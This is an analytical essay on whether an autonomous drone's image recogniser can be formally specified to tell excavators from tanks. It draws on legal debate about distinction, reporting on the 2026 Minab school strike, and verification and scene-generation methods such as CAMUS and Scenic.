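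The point about vision has held up less well. Sharkey wrote that sensors might detect that something is a human but not much else, and expected at most limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Image models can now describe uniforms, weapons and raised hands in ordinary photographs. This progress helps with the rows of the table about visible things, but not with those about plans and hidden uses.

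Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, applies the argument to image recognition, saying that no definition of a civilian exists that anyone could translate into a recognition algorithm. Suchman also gives a reason not to expect lawyers to write one. Nobody knows the exact conditions of combat in advance, so military rules let people on the spot judge how they apply. On this view, a phrase such as "definite military advantage" is usable in situations its drafters never imagined because it is open-ended. A more exact rule would be easier to program, but it would give wrong answers in some of those situations.

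### Schmitt's reply about empty battlefields

The campaign group Human Rights Watch took a position close to Sharkey's in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which held that fully autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied that a weapon can be lawful without that ability because not every battlefield contains civilians. A commander could use such a weapon against a tank formation in remote desert, or against warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, without endangering civilians.

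The reply depends on the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful weapon. Schmitt's example is the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile was inaccurate but lawful in itself, because it could hit troops in open desert or very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians. Firing it at cities was unlawful because it couldn't reliably hit the military objectives inside them. Similarly, a weapon that can't recognise civilians can be used lawfully in some places but not in others.

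This refutes the claim that every such weapon must be illegal. It doesn't show that a machine can recognise a civilian, because the weapon in Schmitt's example doesn't need to. Somebody has to establish beforehand, from patrols, maps or intelligence, that the area contains no civilians. Even a survey from an hour ago may no longer hold. If the nearest edge of the area is 10 kilometres from the tanks, a pickup truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can reach them from there in ten minutes.

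Soldiers can be *hors de combat* even in an empty desert. A tank crew can surrender or lie wounded beside its vehicle a hundred kilometres from the nearest civilian, and Article 41 still protects them. Suchman raises a more practical objection to scenarios in which anyone present counts as a target, which is that attackers can rely on such conditions less and less as the boundaries of combat zones become more fluid.

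The reply does not apply to the excavator case, because the drone in that example watches a road with both military and civilian traffic. Schmitt gives such a road as an example of a place where a weapon's inability to distinguish does bear on whether its use is lawful.

Schmitt also argues that critics underrate technology and overrate people. Sensors can measure an object's speed and material, pick up nearby sounds and intercept communications, and a system can watch a target for a long time before anyone attacks. An intercepted radio call might well distinguish the contractor's excavator from the farmer's. The proof about identical images then applies to the whole set of data instead of the image alone, and the system still cannot determine any fact that leaves no trace in those data. Because the decision also depends on these other data, a test of the image recogniser covers only part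 of it.

In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq after a close visual pass in which they mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt is right that a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a correct identification. But these crews were wrong about the type of a helicopter and whether an airliner was climbing, which instruments can measure. Better recognisers can prevent some such errors even if they can't tell what a building is for.

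### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that a wall appeared between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026, the school had been open for several years and had its own website.

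Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. One official told The Intercept (2026) that the military had mistaken the school for part of the base. The outlet also reported that the coordinates came from another defence agency and were long out of date. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The full findings were still secret in the autumn. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the Pentagon would not publish them before the 3 November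 elections.

Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike, but none of those cited here describes an image recogniser that misclassified the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to people. In September, Bloomberg cited officials who listed several causes, including overreliance on AI, old intelligence and deep staff cuts in the units that work to limit civilian harm. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises that investigation under a headline that goes further than the findings. The system was Maven, Palantir software that helps staff build and check target lists. Some personnel reportedly expected it to flag the stale intelligence on Minab, but it didn't. Palantir answered that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software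 was at fault.

If the reporting is right, the failure was in the military's record of what the building was for, and correctly labelling it a "two-storey building" would not have corrected that record. But according to Bloomberg, as cited by Erfan, a satellite picture from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The picture should at least have raised doubt, and Article 52 resolves doubt about a school's use in the school's favour. It could not have shown whether the Guards still used a room inside, or whether children would be there on a given morning eight years later.

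According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and correctly labeling one image would rarely be enough. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after the strike, the US military changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and added more public information about civilian activity near targets. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so when part of a base becomes a school, a person has to update the entry.

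## Choosing a specification that can be written down

An engineer can require the recogniser to identify the type of machine correctly, though not to tell a farmer's excavator from an army contractor's. That requirement needs a replacement for the precondition "the image shows a tracked excavator and no tank". The main candidates are a description of the scene, a program that has learned the condition from examples, the performance of people, and a requirement on the whole drone. Each permits a different claim about the recogniser.

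### Describing the scene instead of the image

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, presented in 2020, worked out the approach based on scenes, partly with a doctoral grant from the French Ministry of Defence. Their example is a car that must not run over pedestrians. Over pixel space, the property to prove would look like this:

$$\forall x\in\ ?,\quad \Psi?\,(f(x))$$

The first question mark stands for the set of images that show pedestrians, which nobody can define. The second stands for the condition on the output, which depends on where the pedestrians are. The pixel values don't explicitly give those locations.

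A simulator fills both gaps. Its renderer is a function $g$ that turns scene parameters $s$ into an image $g(s)$, so the engineer can state the property over $s$:

$$\forall s\in S,\quad \Psi\big(s,\,f(g(s))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of parameter settings that the guarantee covers. The condition $\Psi$ can refer directly to $s$, which lists every pedestrian and their position. To check one scene, a program picks $s$, renders the image, runs the recogniser $f$ on the image alone, and compares the output with $s$.

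Using a renderer as the specification avoids the regress in which every definition of a tank is another recogniser. A renderer turns a description such as "tracked excavator at 900 metres" into a picture using a 3D model and some geometry, which programmers have written by hand for decades. This is easier than getting the description from the picture, which requires recognition.

Because the property must hold "for every $s$", it also covers combinations that no tester thought of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A person listing test cases could easily miss this combination. The property includes it automatically if the simulator's parameters cover both the colour of the truck and the brightness of the sky, but not if all the simulated trucks are red.

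They also recommend splitting the system into a perception part $p$, which recovers the parameters from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. Perfect perception would mean $p(g(s))=s$ for every scene. Since small errors often do no harm, they relax this to

$$\forall s\in S,\quad \lVert s-p(g(s))\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The specification might allow an error of 50 metres in the drone's estimate of distance, but the vehicle type has to match exactly because no such tolerance exists between an excavator and a tank. The engineer can leave out parameters that don't matter, such as the shape of the clouds. Separating perception from the rules allows the rules to change without a new proof of the perception part. Girard-Satabin and colleagues have traffic regulations in mind, but a drone's rules of engagement also change from one operation to the next.

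The demonstration in the CAMUS paper is tiny. A short script draws one-pixel white obstacles on a black image, and a small network must raise an alert if any obstacle lies in the bottom half. The paper proves that the network never misses such an obstacle in images 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. The fastest of the four logic solvers tested took 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds respectively, and the other three timed out after an hour at 7 by 7 pixels. The demonstration also doesn't test the central idea, because "a white pixel in the bottom half" is easy to define over pixels, as the paper acknowledges, and the proof didn't have to include a renderer. CAMUS provides a way to state the property, but proving it through a realistic renderer is a much harder problem.

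### The excavator in scene parameters

For the drone, the precondition could read as follows (the thresholds and the camera are invented):

$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi(s):\quad &\text{type}(s)=\text{tracked excavator},\quad \text{tanks}(s)=0,\\
&300\le d\le 1500,\quad 6\le h\le 20,\\
&w(s)\ge 40,\quad v(s)\ge 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

The distance $d$ is in metres and $h$ is the hour of the day. The last line is a visibility threshold, in which $w(s)$ is the vehicle's width in the image in pixels and $v(s)$ is the unobstructed fraction of the vehicle. The output condition is the same as before, applied to $f(g(s))$.

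A program can compute the width from the other parameters. A vehicle that presents a length of $\ell$ metres to the camera at distance $d$ spans an angle of about $\ell/d$ radians, so if each pixel covers $\alpha$ radians,

$$w=\frac{\ell}{d\,\alpha}$$

An 8-metre-long excavator seen from the side at 1,000 metres spans 8 milliradians, or 80 pixels at 0.1 milliradian per pixel. At 1,500 metres it spans 53 pixels. From the front, the same machine may be only 3 metres wide, so it spans 30 pixels at 1,000 metres and meets the 40-pixel threshold only within 750 metres. To find $v(s)$, the program renders the excavator alone and counts its pixels, then counts those still visible with the trees and walls in place.

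The threshold is needed because the drone also has a specification that requires it to report tanks. Suppose a tank in one scene and an excavator in another are so distant or so well hidden that the two scenes produce the same image. Without a threshold, the two specifications would contradict each other on that image.

However, if the excavator specification has a threshold, the recogniser could report every excavator narrower than 40 pixels as a tank and still satisfy it. A stricter engineer would keep the threshold in the tank specification and drop it from the excavator one. The two specifications would still be compatible, since the recogniser can avoid a false tank report at long range by reporting nothing. An engineer who keeps the threshold in both should at least state what the drone does with smaller objects, for example that its software discards every "tank" box narrower than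 40 pixels.

The words "tracked excavator" also mean something narrower here than in ordinary English. The type parameter selects a 3D model from a library, so if the library contains twelve excavators, the specification covers only those twelve, in the paint and poses the other parameters allow. It excludes any make that nobody has modelled, and any excavator under a tarpaulin if the simulator has no tarpaulins. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge this when they say a simulator "defines pedestrians as a certain pattern of pixels". They add that the simulated images must be realistic enough and cover sufficiently diverse situations. A reviewer can partly check the diversity by looking for gaps in the list of models.

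### Predicates learned from examples

An engineer who distrusts rendered images can instead train a program to decide which images meet the condition. Cheng and colleagues attached such a program, which they call a characteriser, to Audi's steering network. Their proof misses some cases. It also starts from the values in one of the network's late layers instead of from images, and it assumes that those values stay within the limits observed on the training data, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's output was between −0.1 and 0.6 on all those images, the proof assumes that it always will be.

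A monitor in the car therefore has to check each new image and raise a warning when a value leaves its range. Even assuming every value stays in its range, Cheng and colleagues could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends to the right. A similar monitor on the drone would warn the operator when the guarantee doesn't apply to the current frame. It wouldn't catch an excavator that produced the same late-layer values as an ordinary tank, because those values are within the range.

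Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, take the precondition from the network's activity. In many networks, each neuron outputs either zero (off) or a positive number (on) for a given image. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the others free. The developers look for a pattern that most training images of a class share, then try to prove that the network assigns that class to every input with the pattern. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the patterns covered 84% of the data.

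In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues widened the patterns by freeing one neuron at a time and using a proof tool to check whether the pattern still guaranteed the class. For the digit 0, this shortened the list from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of test images covered from 71.5% to 98.8%. The largest norm balls in the yearly verification competition covered no test images. On ACAS Xu, a widened pattern covered 32% of the "weak left" region, compared with 4% for the balls.

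Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering all the data of a class could count as a "machine-checkable definition" of it. But such a pattern defines what this network treats as a 0. The proof rules out errors inside the pattern, so every 0 that the network gets wrong must be among the 1.2% of images outside it. If the drone's recogniser reported excavators as tanks whenever the arm was level, those images would fall outside any proved excavator pattern, and the guarantee would not cover them. Only a test on labelled images could reveal how many there were. The digit network had 1,024 hidden neurons, and Geng and colleagues report that such proofs are still impossible for VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014.

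A separate reference network $q$, which outputs "excavator" or "no excavator", avoids this circularity. The requirement is then that $f(x)$ contains no tank report whenever $q(x)$ is "excavator". Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks. A defence ministry could supply one for tanks and test it far more thoroughly than each contractor could test its own. The reference network would not need to be small enough to run on the drone.

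A large reference makes the proof harder, though, because the tool has to analyse both networks at once. Xie and colleagues' experiments used networks with at most 105 hidden neurons and images no larger than 28 by 28 pixels. Counterexamples are also ambiguous. If the tool finds an image that the reference classifies as an excavator and the recogniser classifies as a tank, either network could be wrong, so a person has to check the image.

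When Xie and colleagues checked a property over all of pixel space, many of the counterexamples were random noise, and none resembled the digits in the dataset. To exclude the noise, they added the condition $\lVert x-A(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon$, where $A$ is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and does badly on unfamiliar ones. The counterexamples were then much easier to interpret, but the precondition depended on one more network that nobody had proved correct.

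*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, as the reference. Because CLIP relates images to words, an engineer can write conditions in terms of concepts. For the drone, one might be "if the vehicle has a bucket and no gun barrel, then it is not a tank". The method builds a map between CLIP's internal representations and those of the classifier under test, and uses it to check the condition. The paper demonstrates this on a classifier for RIVAL-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. A reviewer could easily read such a specification, but it means what it appears to mean only if the map is accurate and CLIP connects "gun barrel" with the right shapes.

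### People as the yardstick

Hu and colleagues required software to handle any change to an image that people can handle, and they turned this idea into two requirements. For both, they measure how much an image has changed as $\Delta=1-\mathrm{VIF}$, where VIF is an existing score for how much visual information remains. They set $\Delta$ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". The tolerated limit $t$ is the amount of change at which their performance drops significantly.

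The correctness requirement compares the software's accuracy on changed and original images:

$$\text{accuracy}\big(f \text{ on changed images with } \Delta\le t\big)\ \ge\ \text{accuracy}\big(f\text{ on originals}\big)$$

The other requirement is that the software's answers stay the same under more noticeable image changes about as often as they do under barely noticeable ones. Checking this requires no labels, so testers could use unannotated drone footage. None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. For example, added noise reduced ResNet50's accuracy by an estimated 0.45 percentage points.

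Both requirements compare the software with itself. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 satisfies the correctness requirement because it gets a third of the original pictures right and a third of the brightness-altered ones right. A recogniser that reported every excavator as a tank, in both sunshine and fog, would satisfy it too, so testers would have to add a minimum accuracy on clear images. The correctness requirement also concerns averages, so testers estimate whether it is met by sampling, and it allows individual failures that a "for every" statement would forbid.

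The limits don't carry over to other kinds of image. For frost, people tolerated a change of 0.84 on ordinary photographs but only 0.61 on the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10. The drone would need its own experiment, and somebody would have to decide who takes part. Trained analysts with a minute per image would set a much higher standard than online workers with a fifth of a second. On images where even the analysts confuse excavators with tanks, a standard based on their performance would let the recogniser make the same mistake.

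Such an experiment could still improve the scene specification. The 40-pixel threshold above is arbitrary. If analysts viewed tanks and excavators at many sizes and started to confuse them below 35 pixels, the engineer would have a reason to choose 35.

### A requirement on the whole system

Seshia and colleagues' white paper proposed specifying the whole system instead of its image-recognition component. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), show how this can work for a car that has to stay in its lane. A lane is hard to define in pixels, but leaving it is easy to define in metres. If the lane is $W$ metres wide and the car is $y$ metres from its centre, the unsafe states are

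$$U=\{(x,y,\theta):\ |y|>0.5\,W\}$$

where $x$ is the position along the road and $\theta$ is the heading. In their example the lane is 4 metres wide, so the car must stay within 2 metres of the centre.

From each camera image, a vision system based on a neural network estimates a car's offset from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Hsieh and colleagues use the safety requirement to work out which estimates are acceptable. They divide the car's possible positions and headings into small cells and, for each cell, compute a set of estimates that would not cause the controller to increase the car's deviation. They can then prove that the car stays safe as long as every estimate falls within the set for the car's current cell.

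They can't prove that the answers are always tolerable, so they estimate how often this is true. They tested at least 300 rendered images per cell, and in several cells more than 90% of the answers were tolerable. At 90% confidence, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. They warn against reading this share as the probability that the car is safe, because nobody has established how the sampled scenes relate to those the car will meet. They obtained similar results for a farm robot that drives between rows of corn and must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle.

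In effect, the method derives a specification for the vision system that nobody had to write, which limits how many centimetres and degrees its answers may be off by. This works because an offset is a physical quantity with a true value that other instruments can measure, and because a small error has a small effect and the controller can correct it a moment later.

Some requirements on a drone, such as "stay inside the flight area" and "release nothing within 500 metres of a listed hospital", depend only on positions, so an engineer could treat them much as Hsieh and colleagues treat the lane.

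"Do not strike civilians" doesn't work the same way. Its unsafe states are those in which a weapon hits a civilian, so the description of a state needs a variable for each person that records whether they are a civilian. The engineer can set that variable in a simulator. But working backwards from the unsafe states gives no margin in centimetres, because the drone either classifies a person correctly or doesn't. The drone must still correctly determine who is a civilian before it strikes, which is the requirement the engineer was trying to replace. The image may also contain no evidence of a person's status.

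Narrowing the rule to excavators avoids the legal category but still requires a definition of an excavator. The pedestrian rule in *CAMUS* has the same problem. Girard-Satabin and colleagues split it into detecting all pedestrians and avoiding the ones detected, and the detection part requires a definition of a pedestrian.

A defender of system-level requirements could argue that a whole system can tolerate occasional mistakes by its recogniser. For example, the drone could act only on a vehicle that the recogniser reports as a tank in 20 frames in a row. This rule would filter out brief errors but not persistent ones. If the recogniser mistook an excavator for a tank in 10% of frames, independently each time, the chance of 20 consecutive errors would be $10^{-20}$. But consecutive frames show the same excavator from almost the same angle, so an error in the first frame makes errors in the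 next 19 much more likely.

Another option is to confine strikes to an area without civilians, as in Schmitt's desert example. This rule is easy to formalise because it uses only coordinates, but the commander has to apply the undefined category when drawing the boundary.

### Comparing the choices

The table states each claim for the excavator where possible, and includes the usual precondition around a single photograph for comparison.

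| Choice | Precondition | Claim it permits | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Every pixel value is close to that of a labelled photograph | No near copy produces a tank report | It uses a real image, and proof tools for it exist |
| Scene parameters | Type, distance, hour and visibility are within stated ranges | No image that this renderer makes from those ranges produces a tank report | People can read the precondition and dispute it, and the labels are free |
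| Detector on late layers | The detector answers "excavator" | No image that the detector accepts produces a tank report while the monitor is quiet | It uses real images, and the proof covers only a few layers |
| Activation pattern | Listed neurons are on or off | No input with this pattern produces a tank report | It covers many unseen images without a second network |
| Reference network | The reference answers "excavator" | The recogniser never contradicts the reference by reporting a tank | One well-tested reference can serve many developers |
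| Human performance | The image has changed by no more than people tolerate | Such changes don't reduce average accuracy | It covers realistic amounts of blur, frost and noise |
| Whole system | The system starts in a stated set of states | The system stays safe while perception errors stay tolerable | Physical requirements are easy to state |

For the excavator, scene parameters are the best basis. A reviewer who has never written a program can read "300 to 1,500 metres, between 6 and 20 hours", notice that snow is missing, and ask for it to be added. Nobody could review a list of 480 neurons this way. However, the resulting claim covers only rendered images, which is a good reason to use some of the other choices as well. A reference network can be compared with the recogniser on real footage that has no scene parameters, and a monitor can warn the operator about frames unlike any that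 the developers tested.

Besides a range for each parameter, the engineer must specify which combinations of values make sense. Ranges alone would allow an excavator that hovers above the road, stands inside a house or casts a noon shadow at dusk. To estimate a failure rate, the engineer must also specify how often each combination occurs.

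## Writing test scenes as a program in Scenic

By writing test scenes as a program, an engineer can specify which combinations of scene parameters are sensible and how probable each one is. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) introduced a language for this, Scenic, and used it to train and test a network that finds cars in images. Scenic looks much like Python, but a variable can hold a random choice instead of a fixed value. Each run of a program produces one scene, a list of objects with their positions and other properties, which a simulator turns into an image.

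### A program for the excavator

The program below is illustrative, because `droneworld` is an invented library. The syntax is that of Scenic 3. PyPI, the Python package index, lists a Scenic release from May 2026.

```
model droneworld.model
from droneworld.masks import hiddenShare

param hour = Range(6, 20)
param rain = Range(0, 1)

excavator = new Excavator on road,
    facing Range(0, 360) deg,
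    with armAngle Range(-40, 50) deg

sightline = new OrientedPoint at excavator,
    facing (Range(0, 360) deg, Range(20, 60) deg, 0)

ego = new Drone ahead of sightline by Range(300, 1500),
    facing directly toward excavator

tree = new Tree beyond excavator by (Range(-6, 6), Range(-30, -5), 0),
    on ground,
    facing Range(0, 360) deg

require hiddenShare(excavator, tree, ego) <= 0.7
```

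The first line loads the library, which defines the regions `road` and `ground` and the classes `Excavator`, `Drone` and `Tree`. A class supplies default values for an object's properties, so the program only has to specify what differs from them. For example, the `Excavator` class might pick one of twelve 3D models at random and take the width and length from that model. `Range(6, 20)` draws a number between 6 and 20, with every value equally likely.

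Phrases such as `on road` and `facing` are specifiers, which set an object's position and orientation, often relative to another object. To place the camera, the program uses an invisible point called `sightline`, which sits at the excavator and faces in a random compass direction, tilted 20 to 60 degrees upwards. The program places the drone 300 to 1,500 metres along that direction and turns it to face the excavator, so it looks down at the same angle. The engineer doesn't have to compute any coordinates and can write the specifiers in any order. For example, `facing directly toward` depends on the drone's position, so Scenic determines the position first, following the procedure in its *Specifiers Reference*.

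The `beyond` specifier measures along the camera's line of sight. The negative numbers put the tree 5 to 30 metres nearer the camera than the excavator is, and `on ground` then drops it to the ground. The last specifier gives the tree a random heading and keeps it upright, since it could otherwise inherit the camera's tilt.

The 70% limit on occlusion needs a function that Scenic doesn't supply. Scenic's *Visibility System* page describes a yes-or-no test that counts an object as visible if a single ray from the camera reaches it, so an excavator that is 95% hidden can pass. The engineer therefore has to write `hiddenShare`, which returns the fraction of the excavator that the tree hides.

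The built-in test also has defaults that suit street scenes better than drones. Scenic's *Syntax Guide* lists a default viewing distance of 50 metres, so adding `require ego can see excavator` to this program would reject every scene unless the engineer raised that limit. At the default of five rays per degree, neighbouring rays are 5.2 metres apart at a distance of 1,500 metres, and an excavator 3 metres wide could fit between them.

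### The distribution behind the program

Mathematically, the program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Let $p(s)$ be the probability density of scene $s$ when the program runs without its `require` lines, and let $R(s)$ be 1 if the scene meets all the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The program's distribution is then

$$q(s)=\frac{p(s)\,R(s)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p(s)\,R(s)\,ds$$

where $Z$ is the chance that a random draw meets the requirements. If a program draws $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires $x>0.5$, the result is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

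Scenic requires by default that objects don't overlap and that they lie inside the workspace, the region that the library sets aside for them. Together with `on road`, these rules keep excavators from hovering or appearing inside houses. The simulator has to work out the sun's position from the hour, so that a scene at dusk doesn't have noon shadows. Other unrealistic scenes are still possible. For example, the road is part of the ground, so the tree may stand in the middle of it unless the engineer adds a requirement against that.

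To draw from $q$, the tool makes all the random choices, checks the requirements, and, if the scene breaks one, discards it and tries again. This is rejection sampling, and it takes $1/Z$ attempts per scene on average. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts and a few seconds. If the requirements contradict each other, $Z$ is zero and the loop would never end, so the current tool stops after a set number of attempts, according to Scenic's *Scene Generation* page.

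Pruning saves attempts by removing impossible positions beforehand. If a 3-metre-wide excavator has to fit entirely on an 8-metre-wide road, its centre can't be within 1.5 metres of either edge, so the tool can ignore three eighths of the road. The tool can also prune by direction. If a scene needs an oncoming car within 40 metres, it can drop stretches of road with no opposite lane that close. Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

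A requirement can also be soft. With `require[0.5]`, Scenic enforces the condition on each scene with probability 0.5. The condition then holds in at least half of the scenes, and usually in more. If 40% of draws have heavy rain anyway, a soft requirement of 0.5 for heavy rain produces it in $0.5+0.5\times0.4=70\%$ of scenes.

Requirements also change the distribution of variables that don't appear in them. A 12-metre tree hides ground up to 33 metres behind it from a camera looking down at 20 degrees, but only up to 7 metres at 60 degrees. The 70% limit therefore rejects mostly scenes with shallow camera angles. In an invented example where it rejects a fifth of the scenes below 40 degrees and none of the others, the scenes below 40 degrees make up 44% of the test, not the half a reader would expect from `Range(20, 60)`.

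### Movement and the link to a simulator

Testing a rule that the drone acts only after 20 tank reports in a row requires scenes that change over time rather than single images. At 30 frames a second, 20 frames take 0.67 seconds. An excavator may hold its arm level for several seconds while it swings round, which is long enough for 20 false tank reports in a row.

Scenic controls how objects act over time with behaviours, which are small programs attached to the objects. A typical behaviour makes a car follow its lane and brake fully when another object in the lane comes within 10 metres. The engineer could give the excavator a behaviour that digs, swings and dumps, and give the drone one that circles. Requirements can also apply over time, for example that the excavator stays in view throughout.

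Scenic has a simple viewer for checking a scene's layout, but it relies on a separate simulator for realistic images. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page lists interfaces to CARLA and LGSVL for driving, Webots for robots, X-Plane for aircraft, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Connecting a new simulator requires a library that describes its world and code that passes each scene to the simulator.

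Connecting Scenic to a new simulator can take a lot of work, even when the simulator is similar to the supported ones. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connects Scenic to AWSIM, a simulator for the self-driving software Autoware. Scenic couldn't read AWSIM's maps, so Ito and Azumi wrote a converter that turns each map into regions such as roads, intersections and crosswalks. During a run, Scenic works out each simulated road user's next action, the simulator advances one step, and the new positions go back to Scenic. Choosing a scene took less than 0.1 seconds, and running and restarting the simulator and the driving software took nearly all the time.

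Ito and Azumi also measured how much the choice of distribution matters by looking for near-collisions at a blind corner. When they placed other vehicles anywhere on the approach lane and released them after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs produced a near-collision. When they placed the vehicles near the intersection and released them as the tested car approached, 20 of 25 runs did. The driving software was the same in both tests, so the near-collision rate depends on the distribution of scenes as well as on the software.

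### The car detector of 2018

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to train and test squeezeDet, a network that detects cars in road images. They rendered scenes from Scenic programs in Grand Theft Auto V, with 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather, and trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars facing roughly along the road. They then made test sets from narrower versions of the same programs.

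| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny, noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy, midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the network still found nearly all the cars, but more of its boxes were wrong. A developer who looked only at recall would have missed the problem, and wrong boxes are the errors that matter for the excavator. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few rainy nights, because their default weather settings made rain less likely than sunshine.

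Another experiment started with 5,000 training images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own drivers roam. Precision was 62.8% on a test set in which one car partly hid another. Replacing 250 of the training images with images of overlapping cars raised it to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, without lowering the score on ordinary images. The results varied by several points from run to run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

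They also used Scenic to investigate why the network reported one car as three in a particular image. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision was 50.5% when they varied the background, but 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour. Further variations suggested that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera and seen at certain angles. When they replaced a tenth of the original training images with images of close cars, precision on the general test rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

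SqueezeDet is old and its scores are now only of historical interest, but the same procedure would work for an excavator that the recogniser misidentifies as a tank at dusk. The engineer could vary the excavator's arm while keeping the hour and distance fixed, then vary the light with the arm fixed. All the test images in these experiments came from the game, so the experiments don't show that the gains carry over to real roads.

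### Scenes the program can't produce

A program can place only objects that have 3D models. Fremont and colleagues could change the colour of the game's cars but not their shape. The drone's program is likewise limited to the twelve excavators in its library.

A Scenic program can set a parameter that has no effect on the image, and the engineer may not notice. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, global parameters such as `rain` have no meaning within Scenic, and their values become part of the scene. If the simulator's interface ignores `rain`, the program still runs and the log records heavy rain, but the image shows a dry road. The same can happen with an object's properties, because `with` accepts any name. An engineer could write `with tarpaulin True` and get an excavator without one.

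Tarpaulins show how serious such a gap can be. A covered excavator has lost its most recognisable parts, and the arm may make a long ridge under the cloth. Suppose that 2% of the excavators in the drone's area are covered and that the recogniser reports 90% of these as tanks, but only 0.1% of the others (all invented). The true failure rate is

$$0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.001\approx1.9\%$$

If the library has no tarpaulin, the program can't generate a covered excavator. A million scenes would yield an estimate of about 0.1%, with a margin of error of 0.006 percentage points. More scenes would narrow the margin, but the estimate would still be wrong, and a search for failures within the program's scenes couldn't find a covered excavator either. Once somebody has thought of covered excavators, adding them is easy because Scenic can load a new shape from a file and choose at random between the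 covered and uncovered versions.

The scenes that a range excludes are easier to see. `Range(6, 20)`, for example, leaves out the night. The combined effect of several ranges is harder to see. Because the program draws the distance and the camera angle separately, the drone's height above the excavator varies from 103 metres (300 metres away at 20 degrees) to 1,299 metres (1,500 metres away at 60 degrees). If the unit always flies at about 500 metres, many of the test scenes will never occur in use, including any with the excavator 300 metres away.

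Somebody also has to choose the probabilities, even if they choose a uniform distribution over distance. With `Range(300, 1500)`, a quarter of the scenes have an excavator within 600 metres. But if excavators were scattered evenly over the ground below a drone at constant height, the number within a given distance would grow with the square of that distance, and only an eighth of those between 300 and 1500 metres away would be within 600 metres. The program therefore generates twice as many close excavators as an even scattering would, and these are probably easier to recognise.

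Fremont and colleagues took their car colours from real statistics but gave all 13 models equal weight. A contractor who wants its drone to pass the test has a reason to choose probabilities that favour dry weather and short distances. The defence ministry could supply the probabilities instead, based on flight logs and weather records, and the contractor's engineers could still add difficult scenes. Results for the two sets of scenes would need to be reported separately, because a failure rate depends on these probabilities.

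### Programs written by language models

Reports of real incidents are a good source of scenes that engineers would not have thought of, and language models can help turn them into programs. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports for a benchmark of driving software. The benchmark combines the Scenic programs with 19 formal driving rules and a ranking of the rules. The penalty for breaking a rule is $2^m$ points, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. If every rule ranks either above or below every other, the penalty for breaking one rule is larger than the penalty for breaking all the lower ones together. A drone benchmark could similarly rank "never report an excavator as a tank" above "report every tank".

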